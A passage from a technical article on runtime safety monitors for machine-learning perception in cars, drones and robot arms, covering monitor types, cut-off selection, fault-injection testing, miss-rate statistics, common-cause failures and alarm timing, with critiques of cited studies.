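With pedestrians, the outcome itself is hard to observe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a factory robot with a car. The robot must not hit anyone, and its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest object a laser detects. Emergency braking should stop a car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser cannot distinguish the two. Stopping for everything would make the car nearly unusable, and raw camera pixels don't measure anything a collision rule could use. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the pedestrian detector itself.

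That conclusion is right for a person on the kerb who may step out, but it is too strong for anything directly in the car's path, where a rule about solid objects is often enough.

Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using the hazard analysis to find the situations where a detector's errors are dangerous, such as certain speeds and distances, and building monitors for them. Nobody had tried this for runtime monitoring when they wrote.

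### Three monitors for the remaining errors

Dario and colleagues sort the monitors that engineers can place around a network into three categories, according to what each one checks:

| Monitor | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Are the conditions among those the system was designed for? | Errors under permitted conditions; conditions that no sensor measures |
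| Out-of-distribution | Does the input resemble the training data? | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Out-of-model-scope | Do the network's internal values or outputs look as they do when it is right? | Wrong answers that look normal from inside the network |

Many methods that researchers call out-of-distribution detectors use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these as out-of-model-scope monitors instead, because an unusual internal value may come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

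**Operational design domain.** This monitor checks operating conditions against written limits. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at the German Aerospace Center for a network that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site. On their test drone, the monitor accepts the network's output only between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, at up to 10 metres per second, with the camera tilted by at most 10 degrees, and inside a fixed area. Height is limited because people fill fewer pixels from higher up, speed is limited because it blurs the image, and the fixed area keeps streets and trees out of view.

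Engineers can verify and certify such rules like any other rules. The limits are less certain, since Torens and colleagues set them using the available training data and engineering judgement.

The team flew the drone twelve times over an airfield with mannequins on it, and deliberately broke the limits on several flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The tape does not change the drone's height, speed, tilt or position, so only a monitor that examines the image could detect it.

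**Out-of-distribution.** Torens and colleagues examine the image in four steps, and Dario and colleagues use almost the same method:

1. Calculate four numbers for every training image: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (how varied its shades of grey are) and its amount of edges. Each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each number.
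3. Set limits that cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent.
4. In operation, reject any image with at least one number outside its limits.

If the limits cut off 1 percent at each end of all four curves, the monitor can reject up to 8 percent of images that are just like the training data. Tighter limits filter out more doubtful images but leave the aircraft without a working detector more often. Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers vary together. It can flag an image whose brightness and edges are each acceptable but rarely occur together.

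Four numbers cannot describe what an image shows. An image of an overturned lorry, or of a pedestrian in winter clothes when all the training images come from summer, may have ordinary brightness. Detecting such changes takes a second network. One common type learns to compress and rebuild training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when the network rebuilds a new image badly. Ferreira and colleagues warn that this second network may learn different features from the network it is supposed to protect.

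Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a detector in 54 test scenarios by using the known origin of every image. In scenarios where the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's categories, the detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The median was lower still in scenarios with distorted images or deliberate attacks.

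It is also hard to define a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a network classifies 94 percent of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80 percent when the images are brightened by a factor of two, and to 38 percent at a factor of four. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar, but it is clear whether the network has classified each one correctly. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by the network errors they catch.

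**Out-of-model-scope.** Dario and colleagues use a method called box abstraction, which works on the values in a late layer of the network:

1. Run the trained network on the training images and record these values for every detection.
2. Keep only the correct detections.
3. Group similar sets of values and draw the smallest box around each group.
4. In operation, accept a detection only if its values fall inside one of the boxes.

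A box is just a lower and an upper limit for each value. If $f_j$ is the $j$-th value for a new detection, and box $k$ runs from $l_{kj}$ to $u_{kj}$, the monitor accepts the detection when some box $k$ satisfies

$$l_{kj} \le f_j \le u_{kj} \quad \text{for every } j$$

If a single box spans 0.2 to 0.9 for the first value and 1.1 to 2.0 for the second, the monitor accepts (0.5, 1.6) and rejects (0.5, 2.4) because 2.4 is above the second range.

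The second step matters because a few wrong detections can greatly enlarge a box. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out such detections raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

The method checks the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the network detects nothing. This gap is similar to the case of the missed pedestrian. During a landing, engineers could close it with a written rule that flags any image with no detected runway, because every image should contain one.

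Other out-of-model-scope monitors use the network's confidence, the disagreement within an ensemble, or sudden changes between images. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which method or layer works best. They also cite a benchmark in which several methods performed much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

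The operational design domain is a cone-shaped region of approach. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits for sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. The definition also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the data contained no weather information. Of the original training images, 64 percent met the limits, and the team removed the rest before training.

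The monitors work in series. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the second checks the image. The network then runs, and the third monitor checks the values its detections are based on. If any check fails, the system rejects the image.

The team measured the results with three quantities, where $n$ is the number of images:

$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and refused}}{n} \qquad \text{Residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}$$

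$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and refused}}{n}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, reports one that isn't there, or draws a box whose overlap with the true box is less than 70 percent of the area the two boxes cover together.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced these measures in a more general form. The measures compare expected harm and mission progress with and without the monitor, so an intervention that causes harm reduces the safety gain. Counting images is simpler, but it wrongly treats every error during a landing as equally dangerous and every refusal as safe. A slightly misplaced box may be harmless, and a refusal just before touchdown may cause harm.

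The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all 2,212 images, and the last is the share of refusals in which the network really was wrong:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Warranted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
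| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| Design domain and out-of-distribution | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| Design domain and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
| Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The network got about 447 images wrong. The three monitors together caught about 215 of these errors and missed the other 232. They also rejected about 688 images that the network had handled correctly, which is 39 percent of its correct answers.

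Together, the monitors refused 40.8 percent of the images, but the network was wrong on only about 24 percent of those, or 9.7 percent of all images. Random refusals would have been right 20.2 percent of the time, because that is the network's overall error rate. Refusing as many images at random would therefore have caught errors on 8.2 percent of all images, only about 1.5 points fewer than the monitors caught. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance on its own.

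Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain, 9.7 points, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7 points. Three statistically independent monitors with the same separate gains would have a combined gain of about 10.2 points, so the result shows that the monitors are not redundant but doesn't show that each one specialises in its own type of failure.

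The design-domain monitor should be judged less harshly than its score suggests. The approach cone predicts errors poorly, since the network was wrong on 22 percent of the images outside it and 20 percent of those inside. But the monitor is meant to keep the network out of conditions for which nobody has specified how it should perform, rather than to predict errors. It should also refuse less often in service, because an aircraft on a normal approach should be outside the cone far less often than the images in this test set were.

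Dario and colleagues acknowledge that availability is too low for use in safety-critical systems.

### Zero residual hazard by refusing everything

In a second experiment, the team distorted the same images with brightness changes, two types of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the design-domain monitor could not help. These are some of the results for the other two, again as percentages of all images:

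| Distortion | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution: errors missed | Out-of-distribution: correct answers refused | Out-of-model-scope: errors missed | Out-of-model-scope: correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

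Under mild noise, the input monitor reached a residual hazard of zero by refusing 99.8 percent of the images, although the network was correct on two thirds of them. Switching the network off would have produced the same residual hazard. Under severe noise, refusing nearly every image is sensible because the network is nearly always wrong. Dario and colleagues consider high refusal rates acceptable for rare conditions, which is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land. Frosted blur was more worrying because the monitor accepted most of the network's errors.

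The out-of-model-scope monitor did worse than chance under severe noise. Only 36 percent of its refusals were warranted, although the network was wrong on 82 percent of the images. This is likely because the network often found no runway, which left the monitor with no values to check.

These results make residual hazard a poor measure by itself. Any report of it should come with the availability cost, for each condition separately.

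### Setting a cut-off for an unknown failure

Most fitted monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers a refusal. For insulin delivery, engineers fitted thresholds to data from faults they had injected, but no such data exists for unforeseen failures.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four monitoring methods into 24 monitors and tested each against nine threats, such as new types of object, blur and deliberate attacks. For every test, they set the cut-off in four ways: using ordinary images alone, or adding examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

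The monitors worked best when the team set the cut-off using ordinary images and examples of the threat they had to detect. Examples of other threats did not make up for missing examples of the right one, and they diluted the useful examples when both were included. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary images. Their results also cast doubt on many published evaluations, in which researchers tune and test a monitor on the same type of failure.

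The measure used to choose the cut-off has a large effect too. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, and in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a monitor that refused every image. They then tried the g-mean:

$$g = \sqrt{\text{share of errors refused} \times \text{share of correct answers accepted}}$$

A monitor that refuses everything accepts no correct answers, so its g-mean is zero. F1 can be much higher than the g-mean, as with the input monitor under mild noise, which has an F1 score of 0.48 and a g-mean of only about 0.05. Choosing the g-mean keeps the system available more of the time, while choosing F1, with the rarer class of images weighted up, lets fewer errors through. This choice is a safety decision, like setting the penalty for missed hazards in insulin delivery.

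### Learning a monitor from degraded data

Engineers can also create bad conditions on purpose and train a monitor to recognise them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, developed this method at the University of York and tried it on a network that reads speed-limit signs:

1. They chose two effects that bad weather has on an image, haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel $x$ with a fixed colour $C$, so that $x' = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength.
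2. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which gave 25 degraded datasets.
3. They measured the network's accuracy on each dataset. On the original images it was 98 percent.
4. They labelled each dataset by what the car should do. Above 70 percent accuracy it drives normally (15 datasets), between 40 and 70 percent it limits its speed (7), and below 40 percent it stops or hands over to a person (3).
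5. They mixed the labelled images and set a fifth of them aside for testing.
6. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.
7. They tested this network, and it chose the right label 92 percent of the time.

An advantage of the method is that engineers need to foresee only the effect on the image, not its cause. The monitor responds to blur whether it comes from rain, grease or something that nobody listed. The method also produces a graded response instead of a simple refusal. But it does not protect against an effect that nobody simulated, such as a sticker that makes a 3 look like an 8.

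The 92 percent accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A monitor that always predicted "drive normally" would be right 60 percent of the time. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before splitting them, so the same sign could appear in the training data with slightly less haze and in the test data with slightly more. The test included no new levels of haze or blur and no real bad weather.

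The labels also apply to whole datasets. In a dataset where the network is right 75 percent of the time, every image is labelled "drive normally", including the quarter that the network gets wrong. The monitor therefore learns how degraded an image is rather than whether the network has misread it. Vardal and colleagues note that different labels could lead to more missed risks or more false warnings. For a continuous stream of images, they suggest waiting for several high-risk images before raising an alarm. The safety margin has to include this delay.

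### Monitors that explain their alarms

The York monitor can signal the car to slow down, but engineers can't learn the reason from its output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor whose output includes reasons. It consists of fuzzy rules, which apply to a degree instead of being either true or false.

Each rule has a prototype, a typical set of conditions such as "clear weather, city street, night, very dark image". Write $o$ for the current conditions, $p_k$ for the prototype of rule $k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the spread of the examples around it. The degree to which the rule applies is

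$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

This value is 1 when the conditions match the prototype exactly and one half at a distance of $\sigma_k$. The second part of the rule predicts whether the detector will be reliable. When the monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can look up the rule that caused it and a photograph of that rule's prototype.

The method learned ten rules for a vehicle detector from 6,127 images of real traffic. Eight predicted reliable detection and two predicted failures, one on dark city streets at night and one on city streets on overcast days. The team turned the rules into a readable definition of the operational design domain that excludes both conditions.

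As a runtime monitor, it achieved very little. On images inside the new domain, it unnecessarily refused only 1.4 percent of all images, but its safety gain was 1.8 points and it left 39.7 points of error. For missed cars that could lead to a collision, the safety gain was zero. The study attributes this to the new domain having already removed most of the danger, but dangerous misses remained in 0.5 percent of the images and the monitor caught none of them. The study's collision figures therefore do not support its claim that the monitor improves safety.

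The details of the comparison with other monitors are also unreliable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 40 to 47 percent.

The rules are still useful before deployment. If they reveal that a detector fails on overcast days, which a team might not have suspected, the team has a good reason to collect more training data or restrict where the car may drive. An engineer can also add the new condition to the FMEA table, so a fitted monitor can help fill gaps in a hand-made list.

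### Who assures the monitor?

The main objection to fitted monitors is that they are also learned components. If engineers can't show that a network is safe, adding a second one leaves them with two to assure. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable, but a neural network with millions of weights is not simple. The fuzzy-rule study raises the same objection to earlier monitors that use a second opaque network to predict the first one's errors.

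The objection applies to some fitted monitors much more than to others. Fitting the box monitor and the four image statistics to data produces fixed limits, and a short conventional program then compares numbers with them. Engineers can verify that program like any other, but only testing can show whether the limits separate right answers from wrong ones. The York monitor makes even the comparison inside a network.

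A monitor also has an easier task than the network it protects. It only has to recognise some of the situations in which a pedestrian detector fails, which it can do without finding the pedestrian itself. A monitor that catches half of the errors is worth having if its false alarms are tolerable and it doesn't tend to fail on the same inputs as the detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts part of this argument. According to Torens and colleagues, it asks developers in its guidance to monitor both the operational design domain and whether inputs match the training data.

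The evidence so far justifies using fitted monitors as an extra layer but not relying on them. A sensible design starts with rules on every outcome that the system can observe in time, adds written limits on the operating conditions, and uses fitted monitors to cover some of what is left. Fitted monitors should be able to make the system more cautious but never to cancel an intervention by a written rule. An error in a fitted monitor can then reduce the system's availability but can't disable the written rules. This restriction is safe only when the system has a safe cautious option, which an aircraft seconds from touchdown may not have.

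The team that builds the monitor can be separate from the one that trains the network. Ferreira and colleagues favour this because it brings in safety specialists and makes the two components less likely to share a bias. The teams still have to coordinate every update because the boxes are specific to one set of weights. After the network is retrained, the old boxes no longer show where it can be trusted, so the monitor needs new boxes and new tests.

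## Testing a monitor before it is trusted

Engineers have to test a monitor before anyone relies on it. Real failures are too rare and too dangerous to wait for, so much of the testing uses failures that the team causes on purpose. A reasonable procedure has four stages:

1. Inject faults from the hazard table and check that the right rule fires in time.
2. Inject faults that the table doesn't contain.
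3. Replay recordings of ordinary operation and count the false alarms.
4. Run the complete system with the interventions switched on, so that the monitor's actions change what happens next.

### Injecting faults

The earlier table row for a missed pedestrian is easy to turn into tests. An engineer writes down the correct response, then deletes the pedestrian from the detector's output for a set number of consecutive images, at several speeds and distances. The monitor should ignore a gap of two images because the tracker can bridge it. If the gap lasts nine images, the car has at most half a second left to start braking.

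Deleting a box from the detector's output is much easier than finding an image that makes it miss someone. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can't translate most faults into particular images. They can add fog to a picture, but it is far harder to find an ordinary-looking picture that exposes a flaw left over from training. But because the image stays normal, deleting boxes can't test a monitor that inspects images or the network's internal values.

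Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, injected six types of fault between the perception and control of a simulated car that had to cross a junction through a stream of five other cars. They ran 18,356 simulations, about half of them with fault injection on. Fault injection roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Missed cars multiplied the odds by 5.2, phantom cars by 2.2, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds by 1.8. A team can use such figures to decide which faults to test most.

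The figures probably understate the danger. For each fault meant to last a whole run, the software made one random draw at the start and injected the fault with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. All of these runs counted as fault runs, but fewer than one in five contained a fault. A test log should record whether each fault occurred.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses language models to write fault tests from textual safety requirements. This could save work in the first stage, but tests derived from the requirements will mostly repeat what the analysis already covers.

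The second stage needs faults that the monitor's designers have not seen. The insulin monitors scored well, but on the same types of fault that had been used to set their thresholds. A separate team should choose the withheld faults before the designers fix any thresholds, and should report the results on those faults separately. Once the designers adjust the monitor in response to a withheld fault, that fault no longer tests how the monitor handles unforeseen ones. Even well-chosen withheld faults include only those that somebody could imagine, so a high score is encouraging but doesn't prove that the monitor will detect others.

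### Replaying drives and closing the loop

Recordings are an inexpensive source of real traffic and sensor noise, which makes them well suited to counting false alarms. But the recorded events don't change in response to the monitor. If the monitor commands braking twelve seconds into a recorded drive, the recorded car keeps going, so the test can't show whether braking would have prevented a crash or caused one.

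A simulator can run the same drive with and without a monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) let a neural network drive a simulated car until it crashed or arrived, and recorded all its actions. They then repeated the drive with a lidar-based braking monitor, which could intervene only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. They tested five training stages of the same network, with 2,400 scenarios for each stage.

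In the lightest traffic, coverage fell from 76 percent for the second version of the network to 57 percent for the fifth, although the fifth drove more safely without the monitor. It had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor worked well, and the crashes it still caused were harder to prevent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often per kilometre than the second without the monitor, but 18 percent more often with it.

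Testing the monitor once and multiplying its miss rate by the crash rate of each new network would have underestimated the fifth version's accident rate by 39 percent. Without a monitor, the networks crashed at least once every three or four kilometres, so nobody should apply these percentages to real cars. They do show that a coverage figure can become inaccurate when the network changes.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used another method to cause failures in a closed loop. They recorded a learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as if the road were still empty. With the obstacle in its lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs, and two different monitors prevented every crash.

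The team then put the obstacle beside the lane, where it was harmless. The older monitor has no information about lanes and braked so readily that the car finished only one run in ten. The newer one takes lane boundaries from the learned component, and with it the car finished seven in ten. The two monitors would have looked equal in a test with only dangerous obstacles. The newer design depends on correct lane detection. The team assumed this, along with working sensors and stationary obstacles, so each assumption needs its own fault tests.

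### How many failures are enough

Ten runs without a collision do not establish that a monitor is reliable, because a monitor that fails in a quarter of runs would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time.

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction $p$ of failures. The probability that it catches $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest miss rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

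$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent failures tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One miss in 300 failures raises the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To get back to 1 percent, the team needs to test the monitor on about 475 failures in total, with no further misses.

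The main difficulty in practice is that the failures used to test the monitor must be independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. Suppose a detector fails throughout a 600-metre stretch of fog, and the monitor flags all 300 images. Counting one independent failure every 10 metres gives 60 failures, so the upper limit on the monitor's miss rate is 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent that 300 independent failures would give. The result is even weaker evidence about fog in general, because all the images come from the same stretch of fog.

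The limit also applies only to the mix of failures in the test. A monitor could catch 300 cases of blur and still miss most mislabelled pedestrians. Showing a 1 percent miss rate separately for each of the six failure modes in the pedestrian table would take 1,800 failures.

### Counting false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a monitor checks often. An insulin monitor that checks a command every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about three false alarms a day. A camera monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 0.1 percent means 36 false alarms an hour.

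In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, which ran at ten steps a second, the braking monitor gave false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of steps, or 144 to 360 times an hour. The alarms did no damage because the team had disabled braking until the final two seconds, but a real car with this monitor would be undrivable.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, but whatever caused the first false alarm, such as a reflection, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 false frames an hour then form 3.6 bursts with an average length of ten frames, and 81 percent of the bursts last at least three frames. Requiring three consecutive alarms therefore reduces the number of separate false alarms only from 3.6 to 2.9 an hour, and it delays every real alarm by another 0.2 seconds. If false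 alarms were independent, three consecutive ones at 0.1 percent each would have a probability of one in a billion, or about one event in three years of continuous driving.

Testing a monitor requires many hours of ordinary operation as well as many failures. By the same rule of three, showing that false alarms occur at most once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

If the alarm goes to a person, frequent false alarms can also make the real ones useless, a problem familiar in hospitals and control rooms as alarm fatigue. With three false alarms a day and one real hazard a week, about 21 alarms in 22 are false, and a user who starts to ignore them is behaving fairly reasonably.

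There is little evidence for learned components. Nascimento and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that people acting as a fallback often respond late and lose vigilance, but their own experiment involved no people. The factory studies that the National Academies cite support the same conclusion. None of this shows how many false alarms an hour people will tolerate. A team whose monitor alerts a person should measure how real users respond over several weeks, at the alarm rate it expects in service.

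### When the component and the monitor fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing a perception system to a standard safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Engineers would much rather test the component and the monitor separately and multiply the results.

Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures. Multiplying gives

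$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

Now suppose that 1 percent of the component's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a dirty lens that both depend on. These alone occur at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

The system is a hundred times more dangerous than first calculated, and improving the monitor's performance on the other 99 percent of failures would barely reduce the danger. Testing the monitor on 300 failures would not reliably reveal the problem, because a monitor that cannot detect 1 percent of failures still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through such a test without a miss. Supporting the original figure of $10^{-4}$ would take about 30,000 independent failures, all detected.

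Two channels can fail together even when they share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some cases are harder than others. If one channel fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. On simple image-recognition tasks, Gottschalk and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.6 even between their most diverse networks. If two such networks each misread 1 percent of images, they both misread the same image about 0.6 percent of the time, 60 times the rate for independent errors. Using different sensors reduced the correlation further, but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed by as much as independence would allow.

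Littlewood and Rushby offer a partial solution for very simple monitors. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails when it is needed, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel contains any critical design fault. The probability that both fail is then at most $p_A \times p_B$. If these values are $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, the bound is $10^{-5}$. The idea came from the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which pairs about 100,000 lines of protection software with a much simpler hard-wired system.

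This argument could work for a short program that compares a GPS position with a map. It can't help with a fitted monitor that misses failures in testing, because that monitor is certainly imperfect. Its $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the limit is no better than the component's own failure rate. A simple monitor can also receive bad data. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor algorithm for filtering angle-of-attack readings. The algorithm had no diverse backup.

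According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, and engineers should use a system-level FMEA to look for causes that could make both fail. Tests of the monitor should include those causes. If fog or a drop in supply voltage can disturb the component, the test has to expose the monitor to the same condition instead of giving it clean simulated sensor data.

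### Whether the alarm comes in time

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) states that a monitor has to predict a violation early enough for the system or its user to prevent it. In the missed-pedestrian example, the system has half a second left after the ninth miss. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to process an image, waits 0.2 seconds for confirmation and needs 0.3 seconds to activate the brakes, the response takes 0.6 seconds, and the car hits the pedestrian even though the monitor detected the failure correctly.

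An average delay can hide alarms that come too late. If half the alarms take 0.2 seconds and the other half take 0.8, the average of 0.5 may be just within the time limit even though half the alarms miss it. Testers should therefore report the share of failures that the monitor catches with enough time to respond.

More accurate monitors are often slower to raise an alarm. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a neural network that turns images and written instructions into movements. The most accurate monitor had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on failed and successful runs) of 81 percent. It first raised an alarm, on average, 81 percent of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as alarms at the very end. Liu and colleagues' own monitor had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent but raised the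 alarm after 33 percent of the run. Their monitor is probably more useful, but that depends on when a failure becomes irreversible, which none of these scores measure.

### Better detection, worse landings

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors for a network that helps a drone find somewhere to land when it breaks down over a city. The network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on. A program uses the labels to rank possible landing zones, and the monitor checks the top-ranked one. If the monitor rejects that zone, the program offers the next one. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

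The team used 70 city images, first unaltered and then with five kinds of distortion. They gave each landing zone a hazard score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it contains a road, a car or a building. The monitor's safety gain is the average amount by which it lowers the score of the zone the drone ends up with. These are the results for two of the monitors on images with shifted pixels:

| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain | Added time per image |
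|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the zone again at full resolution | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2 s |
| Also treats uncertain labels as dangerous and runs the network ten times | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 | 42 s |

The second monitor is clearly better at finding unsafe zones, yet its safety gain is less than half as large. It rejects almost twice as many safe zones, and each of those rejections can send the drone to a worse zone or lead to an immediate parachute descent onto whatever is below. It also takes 42 seconds, and a failing drone may not have that long.

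The study is small, and the team reports no confidence intervals. A difference of 0.08 across 70 images could come from about six to eleven landings. The pattern also didn't hold in every case, since one of the more cautious monitors increased the safety gain when brightness was altered. The study is still a good argument against choosing a monitor by its detection score, though not against monitoring itself, since all the monitors improved the average landing.

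### What an alarm is worth

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested what each possible response to an alarm would have achieved. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular points in a task, then tried different actions from each saved state, running 128,340 simulated continuations in total.

The value of an alarm at a given moment depends heavily on the response it triggers. In one set of 66 failed tasks, only 14 contained any point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by simply continuing. The number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, may lower and release its object, then pulls back and tries again. When the researchers weakened the robot's controller with noise, the same script made recovery less likely.

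They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. Write $p$ for the share of tasks that fail, $d$ for the share of failures that the monitor detects, $s$ for the saving from stopping a failed attempt early, and $c$ for the cost of interrupting a good one. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

$$f^* = \frac{p\,d}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s}{c} = \frac{0.137 \times 0.879}{0.863}\cdot\frac{0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%$$

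The numbers are for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress, with savings and losses measured in restarts. Stopping a failure early saves only 0.09 restarts, partly because the average alarm comes at step 133 of 220. A false alarm loses 1.24 restarts, which cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms. The team had tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but it was 7.25 percent on new data, about seven times the break-even rate. Another monitor with the same target reached 26.5 percent.

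The real monitors rated well on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none did better on cost than leaving the robot alone in any of 15 comparisons. Using the alarms to trigger the scripted recovery instead of a restart cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't produce a clear benefit under the main test conditions.

Monitors could still be useful in safety-critical systems despite these results. Every failure in the study was a task that ran out of time, and only time was lost. If catching a failure also prevented damage equivalent to one restart, the break-even rate would rise to roughly 11 percent and the same monitor would be worth using, provided its alarm came before the damage. One of the monitors did save time in some tests where failures were more common.

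The timeouts also distorted the accuracy scores. Because every failed task lasted exactly 220 steps, a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. Comparing a monitor with a crude alternative like this takes little effort and can expose an inflated score.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor deciding whether to trust a monitor should ask for:

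- the number of independent failures tested for each failure mode, the number missed, and the resulting 95 percent limit on the miss rate
- the same figures for faults withheld from the designers, and who chose those faults
- false alarms per hour or day of ordinary operation, measured on data that played no part in setting the thresholds
- the share of failures caught with enough time left to respond, and the longest delays
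- closed-loop results with and without the monitor in the same scenarios, including harmless ones
- any harm that unnecessary interventions caused
- everything the component and the monitor share, such as sensors, training data, power and clocks, with tests in which each shared item fails
- a comparison with a simple timer and with random alarms at the same rate
- the responses of real users, if the alarm goes to a person
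- the exact versions of the component and the monitor in each test, and which tests the team repeated after the last retraining

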